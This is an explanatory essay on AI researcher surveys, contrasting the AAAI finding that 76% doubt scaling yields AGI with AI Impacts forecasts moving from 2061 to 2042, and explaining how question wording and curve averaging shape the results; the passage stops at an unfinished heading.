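# Why AI researchers doubt that scaling leads to AGI while their forecast dates for it move earlier

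## Two survey results that seem to disagree

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, unlike systems that do one thing very well, such as playing chess. Several large companies are trying to build it, and some of their executives have talked of it arriving within a few years. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, notes that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. People who cannot assess the technology themselves therefore have good reason to ask what AI researchers who are not executives think. Researchers have answered surveys on the future of AI since at least 2009.

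Two results from these questionnaires appear to pull in opposite directions.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The panel also surveyed the society's wider community, and 475 people responded, according to AAAI (2025). Much of the industry had bet on making current AI systems bigger, but 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

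The other result comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to outperform people at every task. AI Impacts combines their answers into a single forecast and reports the year in which that forecast reaches a 50% chance. In the 2016 survey, that year was 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that it moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The year had moved to 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

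Most researchers in one survey doubt that the current method will lead to AGI, while researchers in another keep forecasting earlier dates for it. Why would the forecasts move earlier if the method is unlikely to work?

### A question about method and a question about time

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models, without changing the basic method. The language models behind ChatGPT and similar products are neural networks that learn by predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. Larger networks with more text and computation make better predictions. The improvement follows a fairly regular curve called a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation cuts the prediction error by roughly the same proportion. This regularity makes scaling attractive to companies because they can budget for improvement in advance.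 But the curve only describes errors in predicting text, and doesn't show whether reducing them further will lead to general intelligence. The AAAI asked its community for an opinion on that question.

The AAAI question was a *pathway question*, about whether a particular method would lead to AGI. Such questions usually set no date. A respondent who answers "very unlikely" has judged only scaling. She may think that some other method will lead to AGI in five years or a hundred, or that none ever will. A respondent who answers "yes" may still believe that the necessary chips and power stations will take half a century to build.

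AI Impacts asks a *date question*, about when AI will reach a given level by any method. The level is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible rather than what society has adopted, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. It defines HLMI without mentioning scaling or neural networks, so a researcher who thinks scaling will never reach HLMI still has to answer, and has to account for the chance that someone finds a better method.

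The form of the answer also differs. Respondents to a date question like this one give a *probability forecast*, a set of chances spread over time, rather than a single year. For example, someone might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The chances are cumulative, so the curve through them can't fall. The *50% year* is the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the milestone has become feasible. AI Impacts averages many people's answers into one such curve, and the dates it publishes are points on that curve.

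A 50% year is only one point on a forecast curve. The combined forecast from 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which leaves an even chance that it comes later than 2047 or not at all. Two forecasts can also have the same 50% year and differ widely at other dates. Suppose one researcher gives 10% by 2035, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2050, and a colleague gives 10% by 2028, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2120. They disagree about how likely HLMI is at earlier and later dates, and therefore about how much to worry about the next few years. The real respondents differed widely too. Grace and colleagues plot a sample of individual forecasts around their average, and the curves are scattered across the whole chart.

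Public argument about AGI tends to mix claims about when it will arrive with claims about which methods will produce it. In Barfield's article, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talk about timing. Altman says that systems that point to AGI are "coming into view", and Amodei says that the milestone could come as early as 2026. The replies, from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and from the AAAI's respondents, are about method. LeCun says that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. He could be right even if a different kind of system arrived early, and scaling could work even if Amodei was wrong about 2026.

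### The main surveys

Three groups besides the AAAI and AI Impacts have asked researchers relevant questions. Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022, which surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They published it as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has a standing panel of experts, which it introduced in *Introducing LEAP*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an overview of the field, reports how the panel expects AI to affect society by 2040. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account, reports the results.

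| Survey | Held | Respondents | Kind of question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2016 | 352 | Date | 50% year for HLMI: 2061 |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | May–June 2022 | 480 | Pathway | 17% agree that scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem |
| AI Impacts 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | Date | 50% year for HLMI: 2060 |
| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | Date | 50% year for HLMI: 2047 |
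| AI Impacts 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | Date | 50% year for HLMI: 2042 |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 | Pathway | 76% think scaling up current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Published 2025 | Standing expert panel | Effects by a fixed year | Median expert: by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 | Both | 52.4% say AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough; 66% say AGI exists already or will within five years |

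Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey where Grace and colleagues give 2060, a difference too small to matter here. In total, 475 people took part in the AAAI's survey, but they chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may be based on fewer people. The institute's entry is a forecast of how much AI will matter by 2040, not when AGI will arrive, so its 2040 is not comparable with AI Impacts' 50% years.

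The four AI Impacts surveys are the best evidence that forecasts have moved, because the group has largely kept its questions the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes that year's survey as a rerun of the 2016 one, with almost identical questions put to authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 follow-up reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so it fits the series poorly. In 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. That change alone could have shifted the result, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

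In 2016 the 50% year was 45 years away, in 2061. In December 2024 it was 18 years away, in 2042. Eight of the 27 years' difference are due to the passage of time. The other 19 reflect a change in researchers' opinions or in which researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The forecast moved only one year earlier between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then 18 years earlier by the end of 2024. ChatGPT came out during that second period, in November 2022, but the dates alone don't show how much of the shift it caused.

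AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year for HLMI came forward by thirteen years, but the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys came forward by only one year on average. Of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, researchers had since moved 15 to later dates and only three to earlier ones. The claim that forecasts keep moving earlier therefore fits the HLMI series but not AI Impacts' questions as a whole, and the sharp change in the HLMI forecast did not come from a matching shift on each task.

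Cybernews asked the same 103 researchers both kinds of question and found both patterns. 22.3% said AGI exists already, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five years. Yet 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 26.2% said current methods might be enough and only 19.4% said they were enough. With a sample this small, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, so the 52.4% doesn't establish that most researchers hold this view. The combination is still striking because the same people answered both questions, so differences between two organisations' samples can't explain it.

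### How doubt about a method became a forecast

The Ukrainian technology site Mezha, relaying a Gizmodo story about the AAAI figure, announced in its headline that AGI "is still a long way off". That is a claim about time, which the scaling question did not ask about. Mezha is more careful in the first sentence of *Researchers warn*, where it writes that leading researchers have concluded that the current trajectory of AI development is unlikely to lead to AGI. That is close to what the AAAI's respondents said.

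The headline follows from the 76% only if one assumes that, if scaling fails, its replacement will take a long time to find. Plenty of researchers may believe this, and some do. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, an AAAI fellow, told Barfield that it would take a long time, "if ever", for computers to match human intelligence. But Kersting was giving his own view in an interview. We can't infer from the 76% how many of the AAAI's respondents share it, because a respondent who expects a breakthrough next year and one who expects none this century could both have answered "very unlikely".

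People on the other side of the argument make the same mistake if they cite the forecast's move from 2061 to 2042 as proof that researchers have come to trust the industry's current method. They are adding a premise, because AI Impacts did not ask its respondents which method they had in mind.

### Candidate explanations

The two results may look so far apart partly because the questions differed, but there are at least three other possible reasons. First, the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it, as The Decoder points out, while AI Impacts sets a very demanding standard. AI Impacts' dates also depend on the wording. When it asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% year was 2098 rather than 2042. Second, the surveys reached different groups. The AAAI surveyed its own community, most of it academic, whereas AI Impacts writes to people who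 have recently published at particular venues, and views may differ by workplace. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those in the leading companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that rely on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a related worry that expert surveys in general may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Third, the surveys took place at different times. The AAAI panel did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, AI Impacts' series runs from 2016 to December 2024, and Cybernews asked its questions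 in October 2026, so "current approaches" may not have meant the same systems to everyone who answered.

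## What respondents were asked about scaling, and what they answered

Each chapter of the AAAI report ends with a short summary of the wider community's views on its topic. The chapter on AGI covers scaling in one sentence, which cites the 76% figure for "scaling up current AI approaches" as a sign of doubt that current machine learning is enough for general intelligence.

That sentence combines "unlikely" and "very unlikely" into one percentage, so a reader can't tell how many people chose "very unlikely". The remaining 24% might include both people who thought success was likely and people with no firm view. The sentence also doesn't define AGI or give a deadline. If the questionnaire didn't either, each respondent had to supply their own.

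It also doesn't say how many people answered the scaling question, and many respondents skipped whole topics. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a robot or other body. The ethics chapter gives no count, but nearly all its percentages, such as 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%, match whole numbers of people out of 160, so probably about 160 people answered. If between 150 and 475 people answered the scaling question, the 76% is between 114 and 361 people.

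A random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance alone could not turn a minority into 76%. Self-selection is a more serious concern, because people who skip questions on AGI may think differently about it from people who answer them, and nobody can say in which direction. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, warns of the same bias in his own results.

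### The panel's reasons for doubt

The panel members and the outside contributors to the chapters also explain what they think current systems lack. According to The Decoder's summary, AI systems in early 2025 struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of events that people have. They also had large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. The survey respondents may have had other reasons for their answers.

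Scaling might help with some of these problems more than others. Long plans are hard partly because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish a hundred-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. Larger models often make fewer mistakes per step, so scaling can improve planning.

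Continual learning is a different sort of problem. Developers usually train a language model, freeze its internal settings and then release it. The model can use what a person types during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the network. A network ten times as large would have the same limitation if its developers trained and released it the same way. Someone who thinks AGI has to learn on the job, as a new employee does, therefore has a reason to doubt scaling even if larger models keep improving.

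Memory poses a similar difficulty. The AAAI panel describes the memory of language models as "reconstructive", meaning that a model rebuilds a fact from fragments spread across its network instead of looking it up in a fixed store. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired the chapter on factuality, says that making AI more factual and trustworthy is the largest topic in AI research, and that most scientists are pessimistic about solving the problem in the near future. The panel's report therefore contains some pessimism about timing, but it concerns factual errors rather than AGI.

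Mackworth's chapter gives the fullest account of the causal problem. A system that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things occur together, while a robot that acts can also learn which things cause which. From text alone, a model can learn that umbrellas and wet pavements appear on the same days, but it can't open an umbrella and see whether the pavement gets wet. Mackworth thinks a body is enough for learning causes in this way but not strictly necessary. He sees "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents with human-level performance, and thinks researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

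### How much symbolic AI respondents thought necessary

The AAAI also asked about symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers encode knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and software draws conclusions from them by logic. A program that checks a proof line by line works this way. Language models instead learn patterns of reasoning from enormous amounts of text. The panel considers the results impressive but only "plausible", because nothing guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises.

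Respondents were asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques AI would need to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Since nobody gave a figure between 25% and 50%, respondents apparently chose from a few fixed options, and 37% must have chosen 50%. People who are unsure tend to pick the middle of a scale, so some of the 61.8% may not have had a settled view.

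It's also unclear what the percentage measures. It could be a share of the program's code, computation or reasoning steps. The panel mentions that generative systems already use calculators and databases to check facts. One respondent might count a chatbot with a calculator as partly symbolic, while another might attribute all the important work to the language model. The same respondents had fairly loose criteria for what counts as reasoning. Only 37.4% thought it required guaranteed correctness, and 23.7% thought it required a formal system and a solver.

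The answers suggest that many doubters had an alternative in mind. Of respondents, 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, also calls for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger" in IBM's *Beyond big models*. Research on such hybrids was already under way when the AAAI ran its survey, so people who wanted more symbolic AI may not have been waiting for an unknown idea.

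### Two other surveys that asked about current methods

Almost three years before the AAAI published its figure, Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers about a more precise claim. The claim was that, with whatever computing power and data "could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be sufficient "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

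Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to take a side, though anyone could call a question ill-posed, say they didn't know or decline to answer. The results here cover the 327 respondents, out of 480 who completed the survey, who had recently published enough in the field. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed or weakly agreed.

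Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree. The average guess was 47%, which was 30 points too high, the largest gap in the survey. Researchers who doubted scaling therefore wrongly believed that almost half their field disagreed with them. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models did not reflect what most researchers thought. If specialists can overestimate support for scaling by this much, outsiders who judge the field by its most enthusiastic voices probably will too.

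However, the claim was so strong that a researcher who expected scaling to solve every important problem except one should have disagreed with it. Michael and colleagues intended it as a strong version of the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. A researcher can accept that as a tendency and still doubt that scaling will solve every important problem.

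In the same survey, 57% agreed with a separate statement that recent developments in large-scale machine learning, such as language modelling and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), are "significant steps toward the development of AGI". Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined because any definition would have drawn objections, and told respondents to use the term as they thought the community should.

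Only 17% thought scaling would be enough for NLP, but 57% thought large models were bringing AGI closer. If everyone took a side on both statements, at least 40% of respondents must have seen large models as progress towards AGI without thinking scaling would be enough for NLP. Even if a fifth of respondents took no side on the AGI statement, that share would still be over a quarter.

The doubters disagreed about what was missing. Of all respondents, 51% thought some important problems would require strong assumptions designed by experts and built into the system, and 50% thought some would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. Since 83% rejected the scaling claim, at least 32% thought both that scaling would fall short and that expert-designed assumptions were unnecessary, again assuming that everyone took a side. They may have expected some new general technique that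 nobody had yet established.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a third wording. He asked 111 AI experts to rate the statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", where ML is machine learning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI, which Michael and colleagues had not done, as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed, though the other 73% included people who chose the neutral midpoint. The average rating was 2.54, about half a point below neutral. Academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29, while the roughly ten AI safety researchers averaged 3.57.

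Field's result is in one way more surprising than the AAAI's. His statement should have been easier to agree with than a claim about scaling alone, because a "paradigm" can include many techniques that nobody has tried yet, and "can" is a weaker claim than "will". But his definition of AGI set a very high standard, which may explain part of the doubt.

| Survey | Claim | How it defined the goal | Time limit | Result |
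|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Scaling up current AI approaches will yield AGI | No definition reported | None reported | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Michael and colleagues | Scaled-up existing techniques will be sufficient | Practical solutions to any important NLP problem | Resources that could exist this century | 17% agree |
| Field | Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | Better at research than the best human scientists | None | 27% agree |

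In all three surveys, most respondents did not endorse current methods as sufficient, so the doubt doesn't come from the wording of a single question. The exact percentages do depend on wording, so the difference between 17% and 27% does not show that opinion changed over time.

### What counts as scaling up current approaches

Press accounts often narrowed the AAAI's finding to language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% doubted "the scaling up of large language models", and The Decoder put language models in its headline. TechSpot came closer to the survey's wording by describing the addition of computing power and data to "current AI models", and Fortune (2025) kept the survey's phrase "scaling up current approaches". Live Science and TechSpot also attributed the 76% to all 475 participants.

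"Current approaches" is a wider term that could include reinforcement learning, models that generate video, robots that learn in simulation, and systems that combine a language model with search and other tools. A researcher might think language models will never be enough by themselves, but expect a larger combination of language models and reinforcement learning to reach AGI. She would answer "unlikely" to the claim in Live Science and "likely" to the claim in the AAAI survey. Respondents who read the AAAI's phrase broadly and still answered "unlikely" were therefore rejecting more than the headlines suggested. Others may have taken the phrase to mean only ChatGPT and similar models, in which case the headlines were roughly accurate about their views.

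The phrase "scaling up" is also ambiguous. Developers who make a model larger usually also improve its training data, adjust its architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and add stages of training. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people who think the present paradigm is sufficient generally allow for "incremental architectural improvements along the way". A strict reader of the AAAI's question would exclude such changes. Two researchers with the same expectations could therefore give opposite answers if one considers a new memory component an improvement to the current approach and the other considers it a new approach.

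Developers make the "large reasoning models" discussed in the AAAI report by training language models to work through a problem before answering, often with reinforcement learning. These models still use large neural networks and a lot of computation, but their training differs from simply predicting more text. The panel counts research on them among the efforts to make machine reasoning more reliable, but doesn't settle whether their success would be a success for scaling.

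Agentic AI, in which models carry out multi-step tasks using tools and sometimes other models, is just as hard to classify. *Position* (2026) presents it as a foreseeable pathway to AGI. The paper accepts that scaling is effective but argues that its returns are shrinking and that agentic systems offer a way around this bottleneck. Someone who agrees could answer "unlikely" to the AAAI's question and still think researchers know roughly what to build.

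Someone who doubts scaling may think that it wouldn't work at any size, or that it would work only at a size nobody can reach. In *Will scaling work*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic estimates that developers have 100,000 times less data than scaling would require, and doubts that reusing data or having models generate more of it will close the gap. The believer replies that anyone whose main objection is a lack of data has conceded a great deal, because they accept that a larger version of a known design could have produced AGI with enough data. Michael and colleagues partly separated the two objections by telling respondents to assume any resources that could exist this century, but the AAAI's result combines them.

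### How unlikely "unlikely" is

"Unlikely" and "very unlikely" have no fixed numerical meaning, and organisations that rely on such words define them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for a probability of up to 33% and "very unlikely" for up to 10%. American intelligence agencies use "unlikely" for 20% to 45% and "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%.

Readers don't necessarily follow a definition even when they have one. In 2009, the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how people understood sentences from the climate panel's reports. People tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the official definitions allowed, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the climate scientists intended.

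This matters a good deal for interpreting the 76%. Suppose every doubter in the AAAI survey gave scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI, and everyone else gave it 60%. The average would be 37%, which is better than one in three, and companies have invested heavily on worse odds. If the doubters gave it only 5%, the average would be 18%, but 76% of respondents would still count as doubters.

The question also set no deadline, so a respondent might have considered whether scaling would produce AGI in the next ten years, in her lifetime or ever. Someone who expected it to do so in about 2090 could reasonably have given either answer, depending on which period she had in mind.

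### The case for scaling

Believers in scaling reply to the majority that the method has often done better than its critics expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the power laws behind scaling have been remarkably consistent within deep learning. Peter Norvig of Google, a well-known supporter of large models, contributed to the AAAI's chapter on AGI. In a 2023 passage that *Position* quotes, he and his colleague Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that the language models of the time had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI.

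The disagreement is clearest in judgements about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a member of the AAAI panel, told reporters in 2025 that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4 came out. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* reports results that seem to contradict him. Its overall "AGI score" gives equal weight to a model's test results on ten capabilities, such as mathematics and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

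The score more than doubled in two and a half years, which is good evidence that AI improved more than incrementally between the two models. It is weaker evidence that scaling, the subject of Russell's remark, was the reason. The main improvements in GPT-5 were support for images and audio, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). Developers can achieve each of these partly through more computation and partly through changes in design or training.

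A score of 57% also doesn't mean that AI is 57% of the way to AGI. The score weights ten capabilities equally, so a model that was perfect at nine but could not learn from experience would score 90%. AI Frontiers names visual processing and continual learning as the most substantial remaining challenges, and continual learning was also on the AAAI panel's list. The two sides agree on this point more than their slogans suggest, but they disagree about whether continual learning will take an improvement that companies can add to existing models or a breakthrough that nobody can schedule.

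### What a "no" leaves open

A respondent who answered "unlikely" had only to believe that applying more computing power, data and size to what she regarded as current approaches would probably fall short of what she regarded as AGI. She could still expect progress to continue. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since so few respondents accepted the scaling claim, most of that 73% must have doubted it or taken no side on it.

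A respondent who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI could have thought the missing piece was anything from a new memory system, or a better way of combining neural networks with logic, to an idea as important as deep learning.

AI systems that fall short of AGI might still help researchers find the method that reaches it, by writing code, running experiments or suggesting designs. The strongest sceptics deny this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes their position as the view that current architectures may lack both the capacity to reach AGI and the capacity "to *invent the architectures that would*". Improvements in language models give these sceptics no reason to expect AGI sooner. But for a milder sceptic, each improvement gives researchers a better tool for finding a replacement, so she could answer "very unlikely" to the AAAI's question and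 still move her forecast for AGI earlier every year.

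## How surveys turn individual guesses into one arrival date

AI Impacts fits a curve to three numbers from each researcher, then averages the curves to get a combined forecast. These choices affect what we can infer from a change in the forecast year, including whether most researchers changed their minds or only some did.

### From three numbers to a curve

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the *fixed-probabilities* version). It asks the other half for the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the *fixed-years* version). In 2023, 1,714 people answered one of the two versions.

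Because respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption, a researcher who fears a war or a pandemic may give HLMI a higher chance than she thinks it has. Suppose she puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50% if science runs smoothly and 20% if it doesn't, and thinks there is a one in five risk of serious disruption. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 44%, but she should tell AI Impacts 50%.

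AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three points to get a probability for every year. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves in which the chance of arrival at about time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*). The number *k* controls the curve's shape, and *θ* stretches or compresses it in time. For each respondent, a computer searches for the values of *k* and *θ* that bring the cumulative curve closest to the three points.

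A gamma curve often fits a person's answers well. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the median responses in the fixed-probabilities version were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* of about 17 years reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53, so it would closely match a person who gave those three answers.

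The gamma curve is less suitable for someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive, because every such curve eventually climbs to 100%. In the fixed-probabilities version, the closest respondents can come to "never" is to type a very large number. Some evidently did, since the mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. The difference between "never" and "in half a million years" hardly matters for forecasts about this century, because either answer adds almost nothing to the average probability that HLMI arrives by 2100.

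### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts then takes the mean of the individual curves, year by year:

F̄(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Here F₁(*t*) is the probability of HLMI by year *t* on the first respondent's curve, and *n* is the number of respondents. The published 50% year is the year when F̄(*t*) reaches 0.5.

In an invented example of this, Ana, Ben and Chloe give the forecasts below. Ana then reads about a new AI system and changes her forecast, while Ben and Chloe don't.

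| Chance of HLMI by | Ana before | Ana after | Ben | Chloe | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 11% | 50% | 10% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| 2040 | 29% | 80% | 22% | 9% | 20% | 37% |
| 2050 | 50% | 92% | 36% | 22% | 36% | 50% |
| 2060 | 67% | 97% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 2080 | 84% | 99% | 76% | 50% | 70% | 75% |

At first, the three people's 50% years are 2050, 2060 and 2080. The median is 2060, and the average curve also reaches 50% in 2060. Ana then changes her mind, and her 50% year moves from 2050 to 2030. The median is still 2060, because Ben is still in the middle, but the average curve now reaches 50% in 2050. The published forecast would have moved ten years earlier even though two of the three respondents had not changed their minds. None of the three would now give 2050 as their own 50% year, and two would give a later one.

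*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate", and Grace and colleagues themselves call it the "median year". The term is correct in that 2047 is the median of the averaged distribution, but a reader could take it to mean that half of the researchers gave an earlier date and half a later one. AI Impacts did not calculate the year that would divide them that way. In the fixed-probabilities version of the 2023 survey, the median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away, while the average curve for the same group reached 50% after 17 years.

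A minority of respondents could move the real forecast by several years. In the fixed-years version, according to Adamczewski, the mean probability of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40, so it rose by about one percentage point per year. At that rate, the forecast moves about five years earlier if the average probability rises by five points. That could happen if every respondent raised their probability by five points, or if one in ten raised theirs by 50 and the rest didn't change their answers.

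In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling was unlikely to succeed. Suppose AI Impacts' respondents were divided in the same way, and all of them initially gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2045. If the 24% who did not doubt scaling then raised their estimate to 80%, and the doubters kept theirs at 40%, the average would rise to 49.6%. The year when the average reaches 50% would move about a decade earlier, even though three quarters of the researchers would be as sceptical as before.

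We can't tell from the published averages whether this happened. Each round of the survey goes to people who have published recently instead of following the same individuals, so it doesn't show who changed their mind. But the calculation shows that the forecast can move a lot while doubters remain a stable majority, even if none of them expects a breakthrough.

### The HLMI forecast from 2016 to 2024

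| Survey | 50% year | Years away | Time since previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 37 | 6 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 14 months |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 14 months |

AI Impacts first reported a date of 2059 from its 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues explain that small code changes and better data cleaning later moved it to 2060. They still give the wait as 37 years, although 2060 is 38 years after 2022. If such corrections can move the forecast by a year, the one-year change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys is too small to count as a change of opinion.

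The change between 2022 and 2023 is much too large for that explanation. Grace and colleagues tested it on respondents who had the fixed-probabilities version, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times. A handful of extreme forecasts therefore can't have caused the shift, although a sizeable minority still could have.

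The evidence for 2042 is weaker. The date comes from a press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the December 2024 survey, has a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought", which at least confirms that the forecast moved earlier.

The forecast's latest move, from 2047 to 2042, probably reflects a real change among the people who answered, though it only narrowly exceeds the margin of error. With 1,714 random respondents, the average probability for any given year would have a margin of error of at most 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to two or three years on the date. If the same share of respondents answered the HLMI question in 2024 as in 2023, the margin on the difference between the two surveys would be at most about four points, while a five-year move requires a change of about five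 points. The forecast also moved much less than it had in the previous 14 months.

The year by which the average forecast puts the chance of HLMI at 10% also moved earlier, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait fell from seven years to four. That is a slightly larger proportional drop than at the 50% point, which moved thirteen years earlier.

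AI Impacts also has a rough check that doesn't require anyone to forecast a date. It asked respondents how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area of AI had happened since they started working in it. If a respondent thought the field had made a fifth of that progress in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. Grace and colleagues calculated this figure for each respondent in 2023, and the median was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question. The calculation assumes constant speed, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first half. On the other hand, human-level performance in one area of AI is an easier target than HLMI.

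### Two versions of the question, two different dates

Answers to the AI Impacts survey depend on which version of the question people see, whereas a person with a settled forecast should give answers that lie on the same curve for either version. In 2023, the group given the fixed-probabilities version collectively put the 50% point 17 years away, while the group given the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average, and the gap must come almost entirely from how the question was asked.

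The effect also appeared when AI Impacts used the same two question formats to ask when machines would be able to do the work of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities version, Adamczewski found that about 85% of respondents put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. A typical forecast in the first group would therefore have been among the latest in the second.

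One possible reason is that each version draws attention to different numbers. Someone asked to name a year for a 10% chance may think of a short, round period such as five years. Someone asked for the chance within ten years may think that ten years is soon and give a number close to zero. The median answer to the ten-year question was 10%, while the median respondent in the other group expected a 10% chance of HLMI after only five years.

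Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. This is reasonable, but it makes the published year a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers. AI Impacts' headline year in 2023 would have been 2040 with only the fixed-probabilities version and 2057 with only the fixed-years version.

That 17-year difference is nearly as large as the forecast's total movement since 2016. But AI Impacts has used both versions in every round, and the fixed-years version has produced later dates each time, so the effect shifts all the forecasts in a similar way. Even the later 2023 result, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that forecasts came forward than that 2047 or 2042 is the right year.

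### How much individuals disagree

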